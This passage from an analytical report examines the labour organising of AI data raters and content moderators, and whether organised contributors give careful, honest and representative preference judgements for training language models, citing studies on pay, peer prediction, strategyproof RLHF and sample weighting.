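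Moderators have formed works councils at TikTok and at two outsourcing firms, Majorel and Telus. Organising still carried risks. Cengiz Haksöz, a Telus moderator in Essen, described his working conditions to a parliamentary committee in June 2023. Telus then suspended him and barred him from its offices, according to the union ver.di.

In 2025, TikTok planned to close its Berlin moderation team of about 150 people and use AI and outside contractors instead. The company said it was concentrating the work in fewer places to improve efficiency. The moderators went on strike that July, by which time they were mostly seeking better terms for leaving. Through the union ver.di, they asked for severance worth three years' pay and an extra year's notice, but TikTok refused to negotiate with the union.

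Spanish moderators have also gone on strike, though it is unclear what they won by it. In January 2024 a Barcelona court ruled that one moderator's mental illness was a work injury, which entitled him to better benefits. The ruling applied only to him and did not require the company to change how it assigned disturbing material. The following year Meta ended its contract with Telus in Barcelona, and Telus cut more than 2,000 jobs. A Spanish union negotiated over severance, as ver.di had tried to do in Berlin.

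### Suits over who counts as an employee

The contractors who rate answers for expert marketplaces usually have no employer to strike against, since the marketplaces treat them as self-employed. Some have challenged that status in court. In December 2024 a former contractor sued Scale AI and its expert marketplace, Outlier, in California, and others brought similar claims the next month. Surge AI faced a suit in May 2025. The contractors say the companies controlled their work as an employer would but denied them employees' protections, including pay for all the hours they spent on training and tasks. Scale said it complied with the law and would defend itself.

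California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that it does not control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent trade of the same kind. A data vendor would struggle to prove the second, because its business is selling people's judgements. But the state applies an older, more flexible test to some licensed professionals, including doctors and lawyers. These may be the best-paid raters, but they may also have the weakest claim to employee status, and a court might have to decide whether a doctor who rates chatbot answers is practising medicine.

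None of these suits is known to have ended in a ruling that raters are employees. Most American class actions that survive early dismissal end in a settlement, in which the company pays without admitting liability. A ruling would be more useful to a union, because employees can bargain together over pay without breaking antitrust law. Federal enforcement is also uncertain. The Department of Labor investigated Scale's compliance with wage law and dropped the case in May 2025.

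### Few demands about what raters judge

Organised data workers have said much less about the content of their judgements than about their pay. Stackhouse's letter came closest by asking senators to treat the time allowed for checking an answer as a safety problem. The *Ghost Workers* report also calls for companies to treat data workers as experts who can improve AI systems. The Dynamo guidelines set rules for buyers, but these concerned how researchers should treat workers. None of the campaigns described here has publicly demanded a vote on labelling instructions, a share in choosing prompts, or a right to refuse particular uses of the judgements.

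Workers care about how companies use their judgements. In the *Ghost Workers* survey, 52% believed that they were training AI to replace other people's jobs and 36% that they were training it to replace their own. But workers waiting unpaid for tasks have more urgent demands, and raters who know a project only by its code name can't easily object to the client's plans. Demands about use are also hard to settle in a union contract when the contractor that signs it does not decide how Google uses the ratings.

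### Why gains are hard to keep

Secrecy agreements make it hard for data workers even to compare problems. American law protects employees who discuss their pay with one another, with or without a union, but this does not cover genuine independent contractors. A contractor who breaks a secrecy agreement by describing a project may lose her account and be unable to take her complaint to a labour board.

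A second problem is that legal recognition can take much longer than a data job lasts. Google was ordered to bargain with the Accenture writers' union more than two years after the union was certified, and a court could still overturn the order. In that time, a developer could have commissioned 20 consecutive six-week batches of preference data, each from a different group of raters.

Short projects also let companies cut pay between projects. Journalists reported in November 2025 that Mercor had ended a project on which about 5,000 contractors were earning $21 an hour and then offered them similar work at $16. Contractors could refuse the new rate, but they could not strike because their previous job had already ended.

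The buyer can also change contractors, as Google did with Appen and Meta did in Nairobi and Barcelona. Each change breaks up a group of workers who know one another. A union that represents only one contractor's staff then has nobody left to bargain for, even if the developer is buying the same kind of judgements elsewhere.

### Data Workers United

Workers in different countries have started to organise together for this reason. Content moderators' unions formed a global alliance in Nairobi in 2025. No American union was among the founders, although an alliance official told The Verge that the alliance worked closely with the CWA. Workers also get informal help from abroad. The founders of Kenya's Data Labelers Association credit supporters in Germany with mentoring them, in their account for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate their own industry.

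Data Workers United, which launched in late November 2026, is meant to build a wider network. Its members include data workers from Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, the United States and Germany. It has the support of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and Superrr, a Berlin non-profit that has helped works councils at TikTok and Meta. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* that more than a hundred people attended the online launch. One attendee asked how to organise where workers had no community yet, and a Venezuelan worker advised starting by talking to others and collecting information.

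Over the next two years the network plans to offer training, put workers in touch with one another and support them in labour disputes. It hopes to hold a global congress in autumn 2027. It has not announced any agreement with an employer or developer. At the launch, workers asked mainly for visibility and recognition of their work. Such a network could help a union follow a developer from one contractor to the next, which no local organisation described here has managed.

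Data Workers United is funded by the Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest, which is part of the philanthropic network of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. The Omidyar Network also supported Driver's Seat, the drivers' data cooperative that ran short of money. Outside funding means Data Workers United doesn't have to collect dues from people who may earn a few dollars a day, but it leaves the network dependent on a donor whose priorities could change before the congress meets.

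## Whether organised contributors give careful and honest judgements

Ed Stackhouse's letter to senators linked the working conditions of Google's raters to the quality of their judgements. If better conditions lead to better judgements, a developer has its own reason to buy from an organised group. But careful judgements can still be dishonest. A doctor can read two answers closely and then choose the one that pushes the model towards her own views, and a cooperative could ask all its members to do the same.

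### What counts as a good judgement

Some comparisons have a right answer, for instance when one response recommends a dangerous dose. In others, two careful doctors can disagree because one values warmth and the other brevity. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) separates errors, which come from sloppiness, misread instructions or a confusing interface, from legitimate disagreement among people who have done the task properly. It cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which people disagreed about more than 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. At that rate, if people disagree about 300 of 1,000 comparisons, better training could settle fewer than 75 of them.

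Buyers often remove disagreement by taking a majority vote, which corrects slips but also exaggerates agreement. Suppose 60% of doctors prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model trained on their individual choices would score A about 0.4 higher than B. If three doctors judge each such pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, A wins 64.8% of the time and the gap grows to about 0.6. With a very large panel, A would almost always win, and a mild preference would look nearly unanimous in the data.

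Buyers can measure raters' attention more easily than their taste, by mixing in "golden questions" whose answers they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a trial in which 90 people on Prolific each did nine tasks, including two golden questions, and earned a bonus for getting both right. Those who got both right were also more accurate on the other seven tasks. The trial shows that golden questions help identify careful raters, but not that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it.

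A buyer can also have an expert check the work, but the expert may mark down a judgement only because it differs from her own. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, therefore propose showing raters the same pair of answers again to test whether they agree with themselves. This tests consistency without imposing anyone's taste, though a rater who always picks the longer answer would pass.

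Neither golden questions nor repeats work well with ChatGPT users, who write their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. If a share p of people would prefer the stronger model's answer, a user picks it with probability

1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

where η measures attention, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always reads carefully. With p at 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, and a user with an η of 0.2 picks it 54% of the time. After enough choices the developer can estimate each user's η and drop the careless ones. The main version of the method assumes that p is the same for everyone. A careful user who likes the two models equally would look just like someone clicking at random, so the filter could remove unusual tastes along with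 carelessness.

### What higher pay buys

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reports a series of randomised experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, the researchers planted 20 spelling mistakes in an article and paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to look for them. Some workers could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Others got the extra dollar whatever they did, and the rest got no bonus. Each type of bonus raised the average number of mistakes found by 1.3. Including base pay, the unconditional bonus cost $1.50 per worker and the conditional one $0.97, because many workers missed the target.

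The effect depended on the task. A conditional bonus also helped people spot differences between pictures, but it made no clear difference to 220 people who transcribed handwriting or 400 who transcribed speech. The handwriting group already got 95.2% of the words right. The speech group got only 75.4% right without a bonus, but people who spent longer on the recordings did no better, probably because they could not make out the speakers' heavy accents. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses improve work only when more effort would. More effort would probably help people check the facts in two long medical answers, but it may not help them decide which answer has the kinder tone.

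The size of the bonus also mattered. A bonus of five cents had little effect, and Ho and colleagues think an earlier study found almost no effect because it offered a bonus of only 10%. In the medical order, the cooperative's surplus would add $93, or 14%, to each doctor's $667, which may be too little to change how carefully they read. If the cooperative paid the surplus only to the more accurate half of its members, each would get a 28% bonus.

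Ho and colleagues promised some workers that they would be paid if they found at least one mistake. Among workers who could earn no bonus, those with this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it, apparently because those without it worried that the requester would reject poor work. This is awkward for worker organisations, because Turkopticon's organisers campaigned against mass rejections and a cooperative would presumably protect its members from them too. The promise set a very low standard, so the experiment does not show that fair treatment makes people careless. But a group that removes the threat of arbitrary rejection needs to replace it with a clear standard.

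Higher pay has a more reliable effect on whether people finish than on how accurately they work. Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023), in *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*, randomly offered 225 people on Prolific either $7.25 or $14.50 an hour for two simple learning games and a survey. In the two lower-paid groups, 44% and 36% dropped out, compared with about 23% in each higher-paid group. The correlation between pay and accuracy was only 0.16, and there was no significant correlation within any single group. A developer might still pay more, even if only to keep its trained raters until an order is finished.

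Other research on whether higher pay improves quality is mixed. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) lists studies in which higher pay improved quality, improved it only up to a point, or left it unchanged. *Creation of Reliable Relevance Judgments in Information Retrieval Systems Evaluation Experimentation*, a review of similar work on search results, reports that higher pay attracts better-qualified workers but sometimes dishonest ones too. In a survey reported in *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*, one worker wrote that people who are underpaid for a task "will probably rush through" it.

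### Instructions, experience and purpose

In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) found that clear instructions improved accuracy much more than extra pay did. They asked 307 people to sort 100 photographs of building entrances by whether a wheelchair user could get in. People given detailed rules about steps, kerbs and ramps got 85.6% right, compared with 74.9% for those told only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without another person's help. A £3 bonus for accuracy, on top of £4.50, raised the average across all the groups from 78.2% to 80.1%. People with the detailed rules took 15% longer over each photograph, but they made fewer mistakes, so both groups took about 3.4 seconds per correct label.

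However, a researcher had decided the right answers by applying the detailed rules, one of which requires a ramp to have a handrail. A wheelchair user given only the vague instruction might consider a ramp without one usable, and would lose a mark for saying so. The higher accuracy therefore partly reflects closer agreement with a definition that the other participants never saw.

This complicates the argument that organised contributors would improve quality by challenging bad guidelines. If members followed their own view of ramps, the client would see their accuracy fall. If their organisation persuaded the client to drop the handrail rule, the labels could become accurate and more useful. A contractor who complains about a rule alone risks losing her account, whereas an organisation can complain without naming her. Laux and colleagues did not let anyone dispute the rules, so their experiment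 cannot show how much this would help.

The evidence for training is stronger. *DialCrowd 2.0* cites a study in which giving workers examples and explaining why each was included improved quality more than golden questions did. A cooperative could have its best members write such examples, but it would have to revise them whenever the developer changed its instructions.

The evidence that long tenure improves accuracy is weaker. In the photograph experiment, people who had labelled data before were only about two percentage points more accurate, while the detailed rules had six times that effect. Experience may matter more on a medical project, where doctors take weeks to learn what a client wants.

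Members might also take more care because the organisation belongs to them. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) tested a related idea by paying people to mark cells in images and telling some of them that the work had a medical purpose. Precision in that group rose by 3.9% in the United States, a marginally significant result, and did not rise in India. People who thought their labels would be thrown away did worse than people who knew nothing about the purpose. Knowing somebody will use the work may therefore matter more than believing in a cause.

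Peer review would let members catch each other's mistakes, but reviewers face the same difficulty as expert monitors. A cardiologist who reviews a colleague's choice has to decide whether it is careless or just different from her own. She could ask for a reason and reject the choice only if the colleague has no sensible one, but this takes far longer than counting disagreements.

All of these experiments recruited people individually, and none compared a cooperative's members with a vendor's contractors on the same task. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, comes closer by comparing volunteers with paid crowd workers, but neither group was a supplier with voting members and a contract to fulfil. The case that organised contributors are more careful therefore depends on evidence about how pay, training and instructions affect individuals, and a vendor can provide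 all three.

### Handing the work to a chatbot

Contributors can also avoid effort by letting a chatbot do the task. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts, recorded their keystrokes and trained software to recognise machine-written text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated about 30% when workers had no instructions about chatbots. Asking workers not to use them and creating obstacles, such as disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The chatbots' summaries were good but very similar to each other.

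Chatbots have improved a lot since 2023, so the temptation to let them do the work is probably greater now. Cheating on comparisons is also harder to detect than cheating on summaries, because a click on answer A leaves no text to analyse. A doctor paid $6.67 for each comparison could use a chatbot to finish a four-minute task in seconds, and the developer would pay a doctor's rate for AI feedback that it could produce itself for less than a cent. Golden questions and repeated questions might not reveal the cheating, since a good chatbot would probably answer the golden questions correctly and the repeated ones consistently. The developer would also lose the variety in doctors' opinions, which is one of the main reasons to ask people.

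A cooperative's members share a reputation, so they have some reason to report a colleague who cheats. But the free-riding problem applies here too, because the cheat keeps all the time she saves while the damage to the reputation is spread across 500 people. Any vendor, cooperative or not, could reduce the reward for finishing early by paying by the hour instead of by the comparison, and could make cheating take more effort by occasionally asking contributors to explain a choice aloud.

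### Paying people according to each other's answers

If a question has no known answer, a buyer can base one person's pay on other people's answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 such schemes. The simplest pays two people when they agree, which rewards each of them for guessing what most people would say. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture will then just write "lynx", because her partner is unlikely to know the species.

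Peer prediction is a way of setting payments so that honesty is each person's best choice as long as everyone else is honest. The payments are based on how a person's honest opinion should change what she expects someone else to say. Suppose one answer in each pair is better, it is equally likely to appear first or second, and each doctor identifies it 80% of the time. Two honest doctors agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. If each match earns them $10, they average $6.80 per pair. A doctor who thinks the first answer is better has a 68% chance of matching an honest colleague if she says so, but only a 32% chance if she lies. In this simple case, paying for agreement is therefore enough to make honesty her best choice when her colleague is honest.

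The two doctors could do better by always choosing the first answer, since they would match every time and earn $10 without reading anything. In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann describes, Mechanical Turk workers played a simple peer-prediction game many times and soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. Workers paid a flat fee were more honest. The game made collusion easy, since players could see what each outcome paid and had many rounds to learn. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that the researchers had not encouraged the players to tell the truth, which someone running a real survey would do. Still, members of a cooperative could coordinate far more easily than these strangers, because they can talk to each other.

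Some later schemes remove the reward for empty agreement. One scores two people by how often their answers match on the same question, minus how often they match on different questions. Honest doctors score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, while doctors who always choose the first answer score 1 − 1 = 0. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) uses a different method. Under it, giving a meaningless answer is still a stable strategy if everyone else does it, but no one except the first person to report is paid for it.

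Members can still profit from colluding. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that in a large class of these schemes, honest answers can never score higher than an agreement to swap the labels, so that everyone says "second" when they mean "first". Members could also agree on a cue unrelated to quality, such as always choosing the longer answer. If the longer answer comes first half the time, they match on every shared question and on half of the different ones. Their score is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, nearly three times what honest doctors get.

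The buyer can prevent this by comparing each member with a rater from another supplier who is not part of the agreement. If length is unrelated to quality, members who always choose the longer answer match an honest outsider only half the time and score zero, while an honest member still scores 0.18.

Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend these schemes yet, partly because most people cannot understand how they work. Simpler versions have had some success with individuals. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarises an experiment in which the control group averaged 2.08 correct answers, and raters who lost money for disagreeing with others averaged almost half a correct answer more.

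Telling people that honesty will earn them the most also seems to work. In one study in Lehmann's review, people asked how much of their earnings they would hypothetically donate said 77%. Another group, told that honest answers would pay best, said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when the donation was real. But in most of these schemes honesty pays best only if everyone else is honest, which nobody can guarantee. A cooperative that lets members read the payment formula and vote on it would struggle to keep them believing that honesty always pays best.

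### One dishonest contributor

Lehmann's schemes assume that people care about their pay but not about what the buyer does with their answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that contributors want the finished model to suit them. Organised contributors may well have such interests. Family doctors, for example, might like chatbots to tell more people to see a doctor.

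In this model, each of k contributors values an answer by multiplying each of its features by a personal weight and adding the results. Suppose a surgeon values only caution and a nurse values only warmth, both with a weight of 1. Answer A has 0.5 units of caution and 0.5 units of warmth, so it is worth 0.5 to each of them, or 1 in total. Answer B has 0.75 units of caution and no warmth, so it is worth 0.75 to the surgeon and nothing to the nurse. A method that maximises total value chooses A.

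If the surgeon pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes caution, A appears worth nothing to her. Its apparent total falls to 0.5, so the method selects B. The surgeon gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, the nurse gets nothing, and the true total falls from 1 to 0.75.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one dishonest contributor among k can reduce the total value from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. In their example, she claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody values, because it occurs in an answer she slightly prefers. The example is extreme, because each of the others cares only 1/(k − 1) as much as the method allows. With 500 contributors, one person who exaggerates as much as possible can then outweigh the weak but sincere preferences of the other 499.

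The result also applies to methods that estimate each contributor's values separately. Ordinary reward models pool everyone's comparisons, so a doctor who makes 100 of 50,000 comparisons supplies only 0.2% of the data. She could still have a large influence on a topic that few other contributors had judged.

Under a strategyproof method, no single person could gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value, where k is the number of people giving feedback. Collecting more data does not raise this limit.

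In the proof, the possible answers are candidates in an election and the contributors are voters, so any method of choosing an answer is a voting rule. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, any strategyproof rule that allows at least three candidates to win and doesn't involve chance must be a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins.

A dictatorship can choose an answer with far less total value than another. Suppose there are five contributors, and the dictator's favourite answer is worth 1 to her and nothing to the other four. Her second choice is worth almost 1 to her and 1 to each of the others. The rule picks her favourite, which has a total value of 1, over her second choice, which has a total value of almost 5. A rule that only chooses between two fixed answers is not a dictatorship, but it fails when everybody finds both useless. The proof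 then shows that mixing such rules at random does not avoid the limit.

With 500 contributors, the limit is 0.2% of the best possible value. This is the worst case across all possible sets of preferences and does not predict the result of an ordinary project. A method can do better if people's preferences and the available choices follow a simpler pattern.

### The median as a remedy

In one such pattern, each person has an ideal point on a single scale and likes a setting less the further it is from that point. Suppose five people's ideal settings for how cautious a chatbot should be are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The mean and the median are both 5. If the person at 8 reports 20, the mean rises to 7.4, much closer to what she wants. The median stays at 5 because her ideal was already above it, and reporting a number below 5 would only move the median further from her ideal.

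Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to many features. Their method estimates each contributor's weight for every feature, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight across contributors. It then chooses the model with the highest worst-case score within those margins.

This relies on strong assumptions. The value of an answer must be a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows, and the developer must be able to adjust each feature without affecting the others. In practice, a more cautious answer is often longer, so someone who wants caution might gain by pretending to like length. The contributors' weights must also come from a common distribution, so that the median is close to the average when there are many people. Each person must also have judged a wide enough range of answers.

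Even under these assumptions, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in estimating the weights can let people gain something by lying. The limit on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each person makes, so four times as many comparisons would halve the limit.

If each of k people makes n comparisons, the bound on the value lost is the sum of one term proportional to 1/√k and another proportional to k/√n. Adding contributors reduces the first term but increases the second, unless each person also makes many more comparisons. With 500 doctors making 100 comparisons each, k/√n is 50, which is almost certainly too large for the bound to be informative. The method could still perform much better than the bound, but a developer would have to test that.

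### When members report as a bloc

Strategyproofness protects against manipulation by one person acting alone. Suppose a cooperative includes the three people whose ideal settings are 5, 6 and 8, and requires them all to report their own median, 6. The five reports are then 2, 4, 6, 6 and 6, so the overall median rises from 5 to 6.

| Ideal setting | Member? | Distance from a median of 5 | Distance from a median of 6 |
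|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | No | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | Yes | 3 | 2 |

The members' total distance from what they want falls from 4 to 3, while the outsiders' rises from 4 to 6. One member, the person at 5, is worse off. This always happens on a single scale, because raising the median requires somebody at or below it to report a number above it, which moves the result further from her own ideal. A group of friends would struggle to keep her in the agreement, but a cooperative can hold a vote, which she would lose by two to one, and use its income to compensate her.

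When contributors vote on more than one feature, every member of a bloc can gain by trading votes. Imagine that a surgeon, a family doctor and a psychiatrist decide by majority whether a chatbot should cite studies and whether it should use plain language. Citations are worth 3 to the surgeon and −1 to each of the others. Plain language is worth 3 to the family doctor and −1 to each of the others. If all three vote honestly, both proposals lose by two votes to one. If the surgeon and the family doctor agree to support each other's proposal, both pass. Each of them gains 2 and the psychiatrist loses 2.

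Neither of them could have gained by lying unless the other lied too. The deal also raised the total value from 0 to 2, because the votes did not measure how much each doctor cared. But if the psychiatrist had valued each change at −3, she would have lost 6 from the same deal, and the total would have fallen to −2. A developer that sees only the votes cannot tell the two cases apart.

Blocs distort ordinary preference data too. Suppose 60% of a cooperative's doctors prefer answer A, and the cooperative tells everyone to report the majority view. The data then shows unanimous support, and the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers grows from 0.4 to as large as training allows. A developer that paid for 500 separate judgements has received one judgement copied 500 times. Some members might still see this as solidarity, since unions take a single position when they negotiate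 wages. The cooperative could honestly sell an agreed position instead, as long as it labelled the data that way and said how many members had disagreed.

Research on collective action by data contributors suggests that blocs could matter in practice. The listeners who promoted a song through their playlists were such a bloc, and a developer that checked only average quality could have missed their effect. A coordinated group generally has most influence on narrow questions about which few other people supply data. It may want a model to stop misrepresenting its members or to recommend their products.

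### Several suppliers and individual records

The simplest protection against a bloc is to let no supplier provide most of the judgements on any question. The three members in the example were a majority of the five people, so they could have set the median anywhere, even at 20. If the cooperative had included only the people at 6 and 8, and both had reported 20, the median would have stayed at 5.

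Using several suppliers also lets the developer compare them. For the medical order, it could send 5% of the comparisons to doctors elsewhere, which would cost about $25,000 at $10 per comparison. It could then investigate the questions on which the two groups differ, though a difference would not prove dishonesty, because the groups may differ in age, specialty or nationality. The cooperative might object, since rival suppliers weaken its bargaining power.

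Records of each person's judgements make the comparison much more useful. Xu and colleagues call for datasets to include them and point to HelpSteer2, which originally included only the average of several people's scores but later added the individual ones. In the example, a developer with individual records would see three identical reports of 6 and might suspect a bloc, but counting the bloc once would not repair the data. The reports would then be 2, 4 and 6, and their median of 4 would be as far below the honest result of 5 as the bloc's 6 was above it. Only the members' own judgements would bring the median back to 5. The records need not name anyone, because a code number is enough to link each contributor's answers.

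A secret ballot would make blocs harder to enforce. If members send their judgements straight to the developer and the cooperative never sees who chose what, the person at 5 can ignore the instruction and report 5. The reports are then 2, 4, 5, 6 and 6, and the median returns to 5. But a cooperative that cannot see its members' judgements also cannot review them, reward careful members or find those who use a chatbot. An independent auditor could check the judgements and tell the cooperative only which members had failed, although the cooperative and the developer would have to agree on an auditor and who would pay.

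## Whether a cooperative's members can represent the public

Even if a cooperative's members answer carefully, honestly and independently of each other, they may not want the same things as the people who will use the model. This matters little for the 500 doctors, because the developer is paying for medical knowledge that most of the public lacks, but it matters a good deal if a cooperative sells judgements about tone, politics or religion and claims to speak for a country's users.

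How well a trained model reflects the public depends on who judges its responses, which responses they can choose between, and how the developer combines their choices. A cooperative controls its own membership, but the developer usually decides which responses to show members and how to combine their choices.

### Whose judgements the supplier collects

An unrepresentative membership matters only if different kinds of people prefer different answers. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, tested this with a method they call HUMAINE. They recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States and divided them into 22 groups by age, ethnicity and politics. Each person chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models. After at least three exchanges, the person picked the better model or declared a tie.

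Petrova and colleagues ranked 28 models this way. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

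A shift of 2.8 places may reflect only a small difference in taste, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. Age may not be the most important division either, since the analysis left out gender, education and income. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to the kind of balanced sample their paper recommends. They have released their data, so others can check the rankings.

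In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. They had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 models and rate the answers. They then drew small random groups from the American participants, found the model each group rated highest, and checked how other Americans had rated it.

Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that other people disliked. Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that were worse for the population than those chosen by mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better than mixed groups for the population as a whole, but their choices left non-white people worse off. A cooperative could therefore improve the average user's experience while making a minority's worse.

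### What weighting can and cannot correct

Suppose 80% of a cooperative's members are under 35, compared with 40% of the public. If 70% of the younger members and 40% of the older ones prefer Response A, then 64% of all members prefer it. The cooperative can correct for age by giving each younger member's choice a weight of 0.5 and each older member's choice a weight of 3.

| | Under 35 | 35 and over | Overall share preferring A |
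|---|---|---|---|
| Members, unweighted | 80% of the total; 70% prefer A | 20% of the total; 40% prefer A | 64% |
| Members, weighted by age | 40% of the total; 70% prefer A | 60% of the total; 40% prefer A | 52% |
| The public, if older non-members differ | 40% of the total; 70% prefer A | 60% of the total; 25% prefer A | 43% |

Weighting makes the result less precise, because 200 older members now determine 60% of it. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

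1,000² / (800 × 0.5² + 200 × 3²) = 500

The weighted result is about as precise as one from a random sample of 500 people. Its margin of error is more than four percentage points, so 52% is not enough to conclude that most people prefer A.

Weighting also works only if older members have the same tastes as older people who never joined. They may not, since a person over 35 who joins a data cooperative is probably more interested in technology than most people that age. If only 25% of older non-members prefer A, and younger non-members agree with younger members, the true figure for the public is 43%. A reward model trained on the members' unweighted choices would score A about 0.6 above B, while one trained on the public's choices would score A about 0.3 below B.

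The members' answers contain no sign of this error, and recruiting more people of the same kind would not reduce it. With 100,000 members, the cooperative's estimate of 52% would have a margin of error of less than half a point but would still be nine points too high.

Weighting works best when researchers know a lot about the people who did not take part. UK Biobank, a health study, invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% took part. Of the participants, 4.4% reported poor health, compared with 9.3% of the people eligible for an invitation. To correct for this, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues weighted participants to match census records on age, education, home ownership, health and several other characteristics (*Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, 2024).

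The weights removed 87% of the bias, on average, from relationships such as the one between having a job and reporting poor health. But the census had recorded both characteristics. When van Alten and colleagues left the two characteristics in each relationship out of the weighting, the weights removed about 69%. The lower figure is the better guide for a cooperative, because no census asks people how cautious they want a chatbot to be. Weighting also cut the effective sample to 32% of its original size. UK Biobank still had a large sample after this, because it started with almost half a million participants, but the same reduction would leave a cooperative of 1,000 members with the equivalent of 320.

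Professional surveys have errors too. A survey of Facebook users in India in 2021, with a typical sample of 25,000, overstated the share of adults who had received a COVID-19 vaccine by an average of 37 percentage points, even after weighting. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey of about 2,700 people with a more carefully designed sample was off by 14 points. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates and found a median error of 9.8 points. An error of that size could make the public's 43% for response A look like a majority.

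A cooperative could still use a paid panel to check its own results. In the example, it might ask 300 older non-members to judge the same two responses. At the £9 an hour that Petrova and colleagues paid, a 15-minute task would cost £675 before the panel company's fees. The margin of error would be about five percentage points, small enough to distinguish 25% from 40%. The check would fail if the older panellists resembled the cooperative's members more than the rest of their generation, which is possible because both groups volunteered for something online.

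### Which responses people may choose between

Even a perfectly representative group cannot choose an answer that the developer does not offer. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want the reply to mention their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If the developer offers four candidate responses and all are secular, a religious contributor can only say which is best, and the developer does not learn that she wanted a religious one.

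Zhang and colleagues, whose survey of 15,000 people found that preferences vary far more than the answers of 21 leading models, also studied how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples for them in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four responses per prompt. Two responses took opposite sides on a question of values, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's ordinary answer. The analysis focused on the divisions between traditional and secular values and between concern for security and concern for personal autonomy.

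People in every country differed widely in how much they favoured secular values and autonomy, but nearly all the models' English answers to the same prompts leaned towards both. The models' responses matched the preferences of only about 41% of people. A person counted as matched if their average choices fell within the range of the models' answers. The main analysis ignored any choice of the ordinary Llama response, so it may overstate how far people who like ordinary answers are from the models.

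Developers usually generate candidate responses by running a model several times on the same prompt, which changes the wording more than the values. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses included one with traditional values. Suppose 30% of a cooperative's members want such a response, the same share as in the wider public. They could choose one in only 15% of cases, so at most 4.5% of all choices would favour a traditional response.

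Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. They then trained models to express a particular value, using either ordinary candidate responses or these deliberately varied ones. Models trained on ordinary candidates expressed the value better than the original model only about half the time, as they would by chance. Most of the models trained on varied candidates did better 70% to 90% of the time. Asking one model for variety also worked better than collecting independent answers from 21 models.

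A GPT-4o-based judge made all the choices in this training test and also assessed the results. The test therefore shows that a model can learn different values from varied candidates, but not that people preferred the new answers. Meta paid 3,603 people to make more than 233,000 comparisons of varied candidates for a separate public dataset, Community Alignment. About two thirds of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, so cooperatives working in those languages must compete with a free dataset, as English-speaking ones do with Nvidia's.

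A supplier that does not control the prompts and candidate responses cannot deliver representative feedback by itself. It could ask for varied candidates in its contract, and the developer should readily agree because it only has to add an instruction to a prompt. The contract could also let members reject all four responses or write one that is missing.

Who writes the prompts also matters. Kirk and colleagues found that older people talked to models about elections and travel more than younger people did. If a mostly young membership writes the prompts, the reward model will learn less about the questions older people ask, however the developer weights the answers.

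### How the developer combines the judgements

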